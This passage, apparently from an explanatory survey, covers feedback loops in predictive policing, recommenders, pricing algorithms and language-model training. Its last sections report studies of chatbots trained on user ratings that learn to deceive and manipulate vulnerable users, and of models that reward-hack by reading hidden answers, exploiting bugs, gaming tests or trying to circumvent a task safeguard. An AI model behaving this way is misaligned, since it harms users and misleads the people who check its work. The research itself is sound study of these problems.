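| 52.4% (matches the crime rates) | 545 |
| 60% | 14,400 |
| 75% | 24 million |
| 90% | 3.5 trillion |

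With one officer, who records a crime about every ten days, reaching 60 percent would take around 370 years. Over any realistic period, early chance events matter more than the long-run outcome for districts this similar.

The loop runs faster if crime rates differ more, or if the program forgets old records. If the urn keeps every ball, each new one counts for less as the total grows, so the drift slows down. Forgetting keeps the total small. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing per round, using estimates of daily drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. Based on the estimated rates, the first district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the simulation converged to sending all of them there.

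Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as patrol records, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive puts B's final share at 53.6 percent in the 10-and-11-percent example, close to the correct 52.4 percent. For the two Oakland districts, it gives about 60 percent instead of the correct 56.7. The loop still distorts the patrols, but it sends all of them to one district only when the system uses patrol records alone.

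### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. This drops a larger share of the records from districts that patrols visit more often.

Suppose that B gets 90 percent of patrols. The officer then keeps 10 percent of B's records and 90 percent of A's. The expected number of records kept per day is

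- for B, 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099
- for A, 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090

The ratio is 11 to 10, the same as that of the crime rates. This holds for any split of patrols, so B's share now moves toward 52.4 percent. However, the officer discards more than 80 percent of the records in this example. Statisticians use a related method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which keeps every record but gives less weight to those from places that were more likely to be sampled.

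The correction changes only the program's input, so a police department could apply it to software whose workings it can't inspect. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol, a program sold to police departments that assumes each crime temporarily raises the chance of more crime in the same area, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Over a year of simulated patrols, results without the correction varied widely between runs and did not approach the right shares, while the corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

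The correction relies on the strong assumption that patrols find crimes in proportion to each district's true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without it. Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but officers in B record twice as much of it per visit. The corrected urn would then settle with two thirds of patrols in B. The correction removes the bias from visiting one district more often, but not the bias in what officers record there. The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

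### Patrols with real crime records

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replaced the urn's fixed crime rates with records from Baltimore. Over 300 simulated days, it compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. It tested two versions of the older approach, one using a month of records and the other at least a year. The simulations covered eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

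PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and on average it usually spread patrols more evenly across neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more uneven over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of hot spots policing and three for the version with a longer memory. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether one compares averages or trends. The lower count for the longer memory fits the urn model, where forgetting speeds up the feedback loop.

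The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols drifted toward Black neighbourhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault, but toward White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The bias sometimes shrank when new crime reports drew patrols elsewhere, whereas in the urn it grows steadily. Semsar and colleagues warn that some of these improvements may be temporary, because patrols moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's will pass through equality.

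So the simulation shows concentration but not a stable equilibrium. Any equilibrium would shift as crime changes, and 300 days may be too short to reach it. Semsar and colleagues also had to treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If police overlooked crimes in some neighbourhoods before 2019, those crimes are also missing from the simulation's ground truth.

### Recommenders that narrow

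A recommender can narrow what it shows just as the urn narrows patrols, but its users may change as well. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated one user and a system that showed five of 100 items at a time. For about half the items, a click raised the user's interest by a small fixed amount and a missed click lowered it. For the rest, the effect was reversed. They call the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started.

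One simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Four of them soon narrowed their recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. The fifth chose items at random and still changed the user's interests, but slowly. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly changed them faster than two standard methods that had to learn from clicks, so higher accuracy made the feedback problem worse in this simulation.

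Adding a little noise to the accurate recommender's choices made it even worse, because the noise helped it find items with faster-growing appeal. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change. A constant supply of new items worked better, since a system that keeps showing new items can't show any one of them too often, but this helped only recommenders that explored. The recommender that already knew the user's interests and the one that knew which items' appeal would grow fastest both drove interests to extremes, however quickly new items arrived.

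In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) kept users' tastes fixed and tested whether the same items would become popular each time they ran a simulation. The simulation had 4,000 users and 200 items and used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar records. The system began with data on 0.1 percent of user–item pairs, recommended one item to each user per step, and retrained on all the results. When it always recommended the item with the highest prediction, an item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. This instability grew when users were more likely to choose items regardless of merit.

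Occasionally recommending a random item made popularity much more consistent between runs and closer to what users preferred. Users also chose more of what they saw, because the random recommendations gave the system better data. Without them, popularity varied more between runs, as in the video app with three places on its screen, where small differences in the first guess decided which videos became hits. But the differences between runs in this simulation were temporary, because no user saw the same item twice and so everyone had seen every item after 200 steps. Burghardt and Lerman compared popularity before that, at the halfway point. On a real platform, new items keep arriving and few people see the whole catalogue, so an early disadvantage might never disappear.

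More recent simulations start from real purchase records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported that the loop made each shopper's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. The same group revised the finding about individual shoppers in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). They simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month. An adoption rate set how often people chose from the recommendations rather than on their own.

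At the end of the two years, people with a high adoption rate generally had more varied histories than those with a low one, especially on Last.fm. This comparison suggests that recommendations broaden people's choices, but variety fell over time at every adoption rate.

However, the second comparison doesn't show that recommenders cause the narrowing. The adoption rates included zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so part of the decline must come from how the simulated people choose on their own. Barlacchi and colleagues had them consider generally popular items 40 percent of the time, their own past favourites another 40 percent and random unfamiliar items only 20 percent, so their choices will tend to narrow with repetition.

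The effect on total demand is easier to attribute, because it changed with the adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all the sales. For one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When that recommender's adoption rose from 20 to 80 percent, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 percent, and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent. On Last.fm, the same change in adoption made little difference to concentration. In both datasets, the rise in concentration slowed over the two years. A loop approaching a resting point would also slow, but the slowdown alone doesn't show whether the point is attracting.

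### The strength of the loop is an assumption

In all these simulations, the researchers chose how strongly people or records respond to the system. Barlacchi and colleagues set the adoption rate, and Krueger and colleagues set loyalty to grow by 0.03 times interest. *EchoTrace* (2026), which studies recommenders built on large language models, sets the strength of the loop with an explicit parameter α, the fraction of each user's simulated activity that comes from the recommendations. The rest comes from the user's real history.

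The choice can decide whether a loop runs away at all. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule, in which a user's interest in an item changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + b each time they see it. The predicted watch times in the theory of retraining followed the same kind of rule, so even with the same recommender, interest runs away if k is slightly above zero and settles if k is slightly below zero. It might be below zero because people get bored. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody observes interest directly, so it is hard to tell which value of k fits real people.

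A simulation can show how different learners behave in the same loop. In the unit tests, the outer loop changed the learners' behaviour while the rewards stayed the same. The corrected urn, unlike the original, approached the right patrol shares. Neither result requires knowing how strong the feedback is in a real city or on a real website. However, a remedy can still fail when the rules change, as context swapping did on the news site.

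Some researchers now try to make simulated users more lifelike by replacing invented rules with language models. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past choices. This could capture boredom or curiosity without anyone writing a formula for them. But a language model's reaction to its hundredth recommendation is still a guess about how a person would react, and testing that guess requires field studies of real users.

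## Simulations with several learners: pricing algorithms

When several learning systems share a market, each one is part of the others' environment. A pricing program learns how profitable a price is by charging it, but the profit also depends on what rival programs charge, and they are learning too. The usual proofs that a single learner finds its best policy therefore don't cover this case.

Economists compare the outcome with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the sellers would charge to maximize their total profit. The profit gain places a result between the two:

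profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 percent at the competitive price and 100 percent at the monopoly price.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers whose products each cost 1 to make. Customers choose one of the products or buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one's sales are

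q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The competitive price is about 1.47, where each seller earns 0.223, and the monopoly price is about 1.93, where each earns 0.337. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.323, a profit gain of about 87 percent. The price itself is only two thirds of the way from competitive to monopoly, because profits change little near the monopoly price.

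Each seller is a Q-learning program that can charge 15 prices and remembers what both sellers charged in the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations, and the program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. After each round, it updates one of them:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

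In the main setting, the program tests a random price 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues treated a pair as settled once neither seller had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Depending on how much the sellers tested, this took between about 400,000 and several million rounds. At one round every five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take eight years. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and testing, although nobody had told the sellers to cooperate and they could not communicate.

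Pairs of sellers with the same settings ended up at different prices, depending on their history. These prices were usually attracting. In 92 percent of sessions, the sellers' final strategies led back to the same prices (or the same short cycle of prices) from all 225 situations. This test holds the strategies fixed, so further learning might still move the prices.

### One forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round to find out why neither does so on its own. The table shows the average reaction when both sellers had settled at a price of 1.78. Seller A's profit is calculated from the formula above.

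| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |

When A cuts its price, it gains 0.032 in profit in round 1 but loses 0.074 in round 2, when B also cuts its price. Both prices then climb, usually returning to their old level after five to seven rounds. The cut reduces A's discounted profit by about 3 percent on average and is unprofitable in 96 percent of sessions.

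Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be odd if the system were just returning to its resting point. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish price cuts, priced close to the competitive level, as did sellers that gave little weight to future profits. When sellers gave each round 35 percent as much weight as the one before, the profit gain fell to 16 percent.

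The explanation matters because many economists call high prices "collusion" only when such threats sustain them. If the sellers have just not learned that undercutting is profitable, a better learner could exploit them, and a regulator looking for threats would find none.

### Punishment or flawed learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched learning off and tested the finished strategies. A forced price cut produced the same result. But when they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still cut its price in 960 of the pairs, from 1.78 to 1.51 on average. The second seller had nothing to punish, because the raise had helped it.

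Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a threat could in principle respond to any change, but the results of their other tests are harder to explain as punishment. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to a single resting point or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even pairs with randomly generated strategies returned to their old prices in 70 percent of trials. When the trained sellers faced a program that would cooperate until someone undercut it and then charge the competitive price forever, 77 percent of them undercut it within four rounds.

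The most direct test is whether undercutting pays. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs of sellers. But they calculated that the best possible plan against a rival's fixed strategy, allowing for all the rival's reactions, would raise a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. The sellers never discovered these plans because their random testing had died away by the time prices settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium.

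This conflicts with one of the original findings. In the main setting, Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing a best response in about half the sessions, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They attribute the difference to the original test, which, as they read it, checked only single-step improvements. They also used a different training schedule. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still raised profits by 10.4 percent, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

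Both groups also paired trained sellers with new partners. When the sellers kept learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. When learning was turned off, the average price fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sellers had learned behavior specific to the partners they trained with.

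Simulated Q-learning sellers reach high prices that withstand disturbances, but their response to a forced price cut is weak evidence that threats keep those prices high. This may not apply to other kinds of learner, because the audit covered only programs that store their estimates in a table. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a recognizable pattern of reward and punishment among sellers that use neural networks.

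### How two learners mislead each other

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how two sellers can keep prices high without memory or threats. The sellers test prices independently, but each seller's profit depends on both prices, so the errors in their estimates become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

In an invented example of the mechanism, two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 10 if both choose the high price and 6 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. A seller therefore always earns more by choosing the low price, making 12 instead of 10 if its rival's price is high and 6 instead of 3 if its rival's price is low.

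After each round, a seller moves its estimate for the price it charged a quarter of the way toward the profit it just earned. It leaves the other estimate alone. Suppose the sellers have been charging the high price for a long time, and occasional tests have raised their estimates for the low price to just under 10. Seller A then tests the low price once more:

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
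|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10.00, 9.80 | 10.00, 9.60 |
| 1 | Low (test) | High | 10.00, 10.35 | 8.25, 9.60 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 10.00, 9.26 | 8.25, 8.70 |
| 3 | High | Low | 8.25, 9.26 | 8.25, 9.53 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 8.25, 8.45 | 8.25, 8.64 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 8.25, 7.84 | 8.25, 7.98 |
| 6 | High | High | 8.69, 7.84 | 8.69, 7.98 |

After five rounds, both sellers wrongly rate the high price above the low one, and they go back to charging it. Their estimates for the high price come mostly from rounds when both charged it, and their estimates for the low price have fallen because both charged that price too. Each seller is in effect comparing 10 with 6, when it should compare 10 with 12 if the other charges the high price, or 3 with 6 if the other charges the low one.

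This works only if the sellers switch at nearly the same time. If B's first estimate for the low price had been 8 instead of 9.60, B would have kept the high price for one more round and earned 3 again. Under the same rule, both sellers would then end up at the low price, and a seller that tested the high price alone would only lower its estimate for that price.

The bias disappears if each seller also works out what the other price would have earned and updates both estimates every round. The low price earns 2 or 3 more in every comparison, so both sellers switch to it after round 1 and stay there. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that algorithms avoid these cycles if they update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites earlier simulations in which sellers that learned only from the prices they charged could sustain near-monopoly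 prices, while sellers that updated their estimates for every price competed.

Coupling probably doesn't explain all of the high prices in the 2020 simulations, because the sellers without memory in those simulations made only modest gains. But coupling can keep prices above the competitive level without any punishment.

### Tests that coincide and tests that never happen

In the two-price case, the sellers tested prices at random. Some algorithms instead choose their tests by a fixed rule, so identical sellers may run the same tests at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza report that Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that such coordinated tests sustained high prices among sellers using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. This algorithm adds a bonus to its estimate for each price it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total. If two copies start with the same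 records, they always charge the same price, so each learns only what a price earns when both charge it. In the two-price case, they would correctly estimate 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one, but would never see the 12 that one could earn by undercutting the other.

Other researchers attribute high prices to too little exploration by the algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Abada and Lambin (2023) traced high prices to how the algorithms explore, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. *Learning to Charge More* proves that, with positive probability, high prices can persist forever among sellers that never punish each other.

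The 2020 simulations seem to contradict this, because profit gains tended to be highest when the sellers tested extensively and learned slowly. But testing always faded to nearly nothing in those runs. A seller may try thousands of prices while its rival is still behaving randomly, yet learn little about how undercutting would work against the rival's later behavior. The total amount of testing may therefore matter less than whether any continues after prices settle.

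### Sellers built on language models

A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so a real shop is unlikely to use one. A language model is already trained and can start setting prices from a written instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The model's parameters never changed. In each round, a seller read up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself, and then set a price. The feedback loop ran through this text, because both sellers read each new price in the next round.

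Fish and colleagues told the model to maximize long-run profit, using two versions of the instructions with 21 runs each. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither version included an instruction to cooperate or avoid competition. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but the version that stressed profitability led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. They report similar results with GPT-5.2, a later model.

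They also tested whether the sellers' written concerns affected their prices. They rewound runs to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus the cost). Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Deleting the old notes could also have affected prices, but that alone would not push them in opposite directions. This is better evidence that concern about retaliation raises prices than the forced price cut gave for Q-learning, because the researchers changed the stated reason and the price changed. But the effect was small, so other causes probably contributed to the high prices.

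Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that whether language models keep prices high depends on how a company sets them up. In their main market, the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. Language models still kept prices high when they read the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price per round. But when two models instead read summaries and gave probabilities over prices every 25 or 50 rounds, their prices moved toward the competitive price. The set-ups differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but it does show that using a language model is not enough to produce high prices.

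When Bichler and colleagues paired sellers with different set-ups, one seller sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it. The high-priced seller would then briefly lower its price to win customers before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost without settling. This unplanned outcome is a lasting pattern of price changes rather than a fixed point.

### Algorithms, numbers and speed

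Bichler and colleagues also ran markets without language models, pairing seven standard learning algorithms in every combination for 10 million rounds. Prices ended at or near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it. When both sellers used UCB, the price stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, which fits the explanation that the sellers' tests coincide.

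How long the sellers took to settle depended on what they could observe. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what every price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000. A market can therefore have high prices for a long time only because its sellers haven't finished learning, and someone running a short simulation could mistake this for a stable equilibrium.

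More sellers make high prices harder to sustain. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the average profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Part of the fall comes from slower learning, since each extra seller multiplies the number of situations by 15. With more time to test prices, three sellers reached a gain of nearly 75 percent. The average gain fell below 60 percent when one seller entered and left the market at random.

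Letting sellers choose from more finely spaced prices has a similar effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave their sellers up to 200 prices without lengthening the training. As the number of prices rose from 15 to 200, the average price fell from 64 percent to 23 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, but they let each pair of sellers train until it settled.

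These differences make it hard to say how common the problem is outside simulations. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that real sellers commonly use it. Finding out how common the problem is requires field data, such as those in the study of German petrol stations covered in a later section.

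### What multi-player performative prediction adds

Pricing simulations study particular algorithms in particular markets. Multi-player performative prediction gives more general results by letting each learner's data depend on every learner's model. Narang and colleagues (2023) extended the 2020 theorem on retraining to this setting, as Farina and Perdomo recount. Each learner i has its own value of ρ, written ρᵢ, and retraining settles if

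√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ... + ρₙ²) < 1

Suppose every learner has a ρ of 0.5, so each could retrain safely alone. Three learners together have a total of 0.87 and still meet the condition, but four have a total of exactly 1 and lose the guarantee of stability. Adding learners can therefore remove the guarantee even if no single learner becomes more influential.

No-regret learning still leads to a stable mixture without any such condition. Mandal proves a similar result for reinforcement learning agents, but only for local stability. The guarantee of global stability applies only to potential games, in which a single function tracks how much each agent gains by changing its policy, and it holds only up to some residual error.

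A stable mixture can still have high prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, can charge 1, 2, 3 or 4, and compete for one customer, who buys from the cheaper seller or picks at random if the prices are equal. Suppose also that the sellers always charged the same price as each other and used each of the four prices equally often. Each then earned an average of 1.25 per round. Against the same rival prices, a seller would have averaged 0.875 by always charging 1, 1.25 by always charging 2, 1.125 by always charging 3, and 0.5 by always charging 4. The mixture is stable because no fixed price would have earned a seller more than 1.25.

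The correlation between the sellers' prices makes this possible, as it did in spontaneous coupling. Under a stricter test, a seller fails if it would have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. The sellers here fail because in the rounds when both charged 4, a seller earned 2 on average and could have earned 3 by charging 3. Algorithms with no swap regret pass this test, and Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two sellers using them end up near the competitive price when products are identical. Ordinary no-regret learning doesn't guarantee this, although in their simulations Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm, reached competitive prices against every rival except possibly UCB.

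## Experiments with language models

The language models that set prices in the market simulations had fixed parameters, so the feedback reached them through the text they read. Feedback can also change a model's parameters, when developers train it on its users' reactions or on text that an earlier model wrote. Experiments on each of these loops let some parts change and hold others fixed, which limits what they can show about equilibria.

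### Training on users' ratings

Developers usually pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to get higher ratings. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, are free and show what each user likes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from these user ratings.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot answered simulated users, and a second language model played those users and rated the answers. Training then made the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot began the next round. Conversations were short, with one or two answers from the chatbot. There were four settings:

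| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful habit that the user wants to continue | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
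| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It might not have, because the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's answers, and safety training had made most harmful answers rare.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see whether the tool worked, but much less plausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

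A small calculation shows why training favours targeting vulnerable users. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are with vulnerable users, who give a thumbs up only to encouragement, and everyone else gives one only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs up 98 percent of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets one 2 percent of the time. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and responds to each accordingly gets one every time. Targeting the vulnerable users gains it only two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, and it still gives sound advice in the other 98 percent of conversations.

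The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation came with a profile of the user. The profiles described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged without such explicit descriptions.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often stayed about the same after training, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original. The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

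One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This behaviour is harder for a filter to recognize as harmful.

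Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the results weren't specific to one model. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where theory suggests that manipulation should bring more reward. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with the short conversations.

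The main limitation is that the users were simulated and did not change from one round to the next, so the experiment shows a chatbot gaming a fixed source of feedback rather than an equilibrium between a chatbot and its users. Training continued until the ratings levelled off, so the chatbot came close to settling, but the users could not respond to its new behaviour. Real users might learn to distrust a chatbot that lies about bookings, or come to expect one that always agrees with them. In the dynamic-reward model, by contrast, how Bob judges the system changes as the system influences him.

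Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to simulated ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers. OpenAI also withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, which the next section covers.

### Feedback during use

A model can also adapt to feedback while its parameters stay fixed, because it reads the results of its earlier actions before choosing the next one. If this raises its score on the stated goal but makes its behaviour more harmful, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. Alexander Pan and three co-authors introduced the term in 2024, with an experiment in which an agent rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. Wan, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *LCO* (2026) with GPT-4 and three other models, all now old.

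The agent writes a tweet on a given topic, then repeatedly receives its latest version back with an instruction to make it more engaging. Nobody asks for insults, but if a sharper tone makes a tweet slightly more engaging, the next revision starts from the sharper version, and small changes can add up.

Wan and colleagues gave each tweet an automatic toxicity score and compared every pair of tweets within a run. They counted toxicity as rising in a run if the later tweet was more toxic in most of the pairs whose scores differed. By this measure, toxicity rose in 76 percent of GPT-4's runs, 85 percent of Llama-3.1-405B's and 55 percent of GPT-3.5's. Random fluctuation would produce a rise in about half of all runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is only slightly above chance, although its average upward trend was statistically significant.

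Another version of the experiment shows the agent's effect on its surroundings more clearly. Four copies of a model each write a tweet, GPT-3.5 picks the most engaging one, and all four copies start the next round from that tweet, so one agent's output changes what every agent reads next. Toxicity rose in 69 percent of GPT-4's runs. For GPT-3.5, the trend was no longer statistically distinguishable from chance.

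No real audience read any of these tweets. The measure also records only whether toxicity rises, not whether or where it levels off.

Feedback can change an agent's plan as well as its wording. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. The software blocks one deletion because the task is protected. After reading the error message, the agent tries to get around this safeguard by changing the task's status, though nobody told it to remove the protection. The software blocks that change too.

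Errors from the simulated tools sometimes made unsafe behaviour more common. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10 percent of runs when the tools returned no errors. The rate rose to 32 percent when they could return up to two errors, but fell to 8 percent when they could return up to three, perhaps because the agent gave up earlier. GPT-4 showed no comparable rise.

Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a feedback loop can damage the quality it is supposed to improve. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays and another scored them and suggested improvements. Human readers scored the same essays using the same criteria. The model's scores rose and then stayed high, while the human scores eventually fell.

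The model's preferences don't by themselves explain the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds stayed close to the human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history make the same mistakes about quality, so the editor drifts toward essays that both overrate. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would think that the process had settled on a good essay. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human readers scored its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

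The problem persists in better models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, remembering all previous games. The models could also look through a set of files, one of which contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find and read that file, but once a model had read it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never read it.

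Since the parameters stayed fixed, a model could carry the habit from game to game only through its memory. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler possible explanation is that after a model finds the file, its memory contains the location. One could test whether cheating is an attracting state by removing the file for a few games, then putting it somewhere else and checking whether the model searches for it.

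The rate of cheating depended heavily on the kind of opportunity models had. In a wider comparison of twelve models, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer but exploited planted bugs in 28 percent of its runs. Explicitly telling models not to hack reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

Coding agents face a similar problem because they often revise a program many times to improve a test score. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), measured how often such revisions raised the score without improving performance on the real task. This happened in 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8 percent of attempts to improve algorithms. The feedback can also be wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases and found that even the latest models often adapted their code to fit these tests. Training on examples with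 faulty tests removed only some of this behaviour.

Behaviour that starts in context can also enter a model's parameters if developers train on the resulting outputs. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that models discovered ways to game tasks by repeatedly reflecting on feedback, and that training GPT-4o-mini on such outputs may make it more likely to game tasks. A broader question is whether text about how AI systems behave leads later models to behave the same way. Experiments on model collapse don't answer this, because they measure how well a model reproduces its training data.

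### Training on text that models wrote

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality or variety in a chain of models that learn from each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the case where each model learns from the output of the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the two stages they distinguish. The models lose rare content in early collapse, and their output loses most of its variety in late collapse.

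Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text. The first model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words of that text, and each later model learns them from 1,000 words written by the model before it. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, the first model never writes it, so no later model can learn it.

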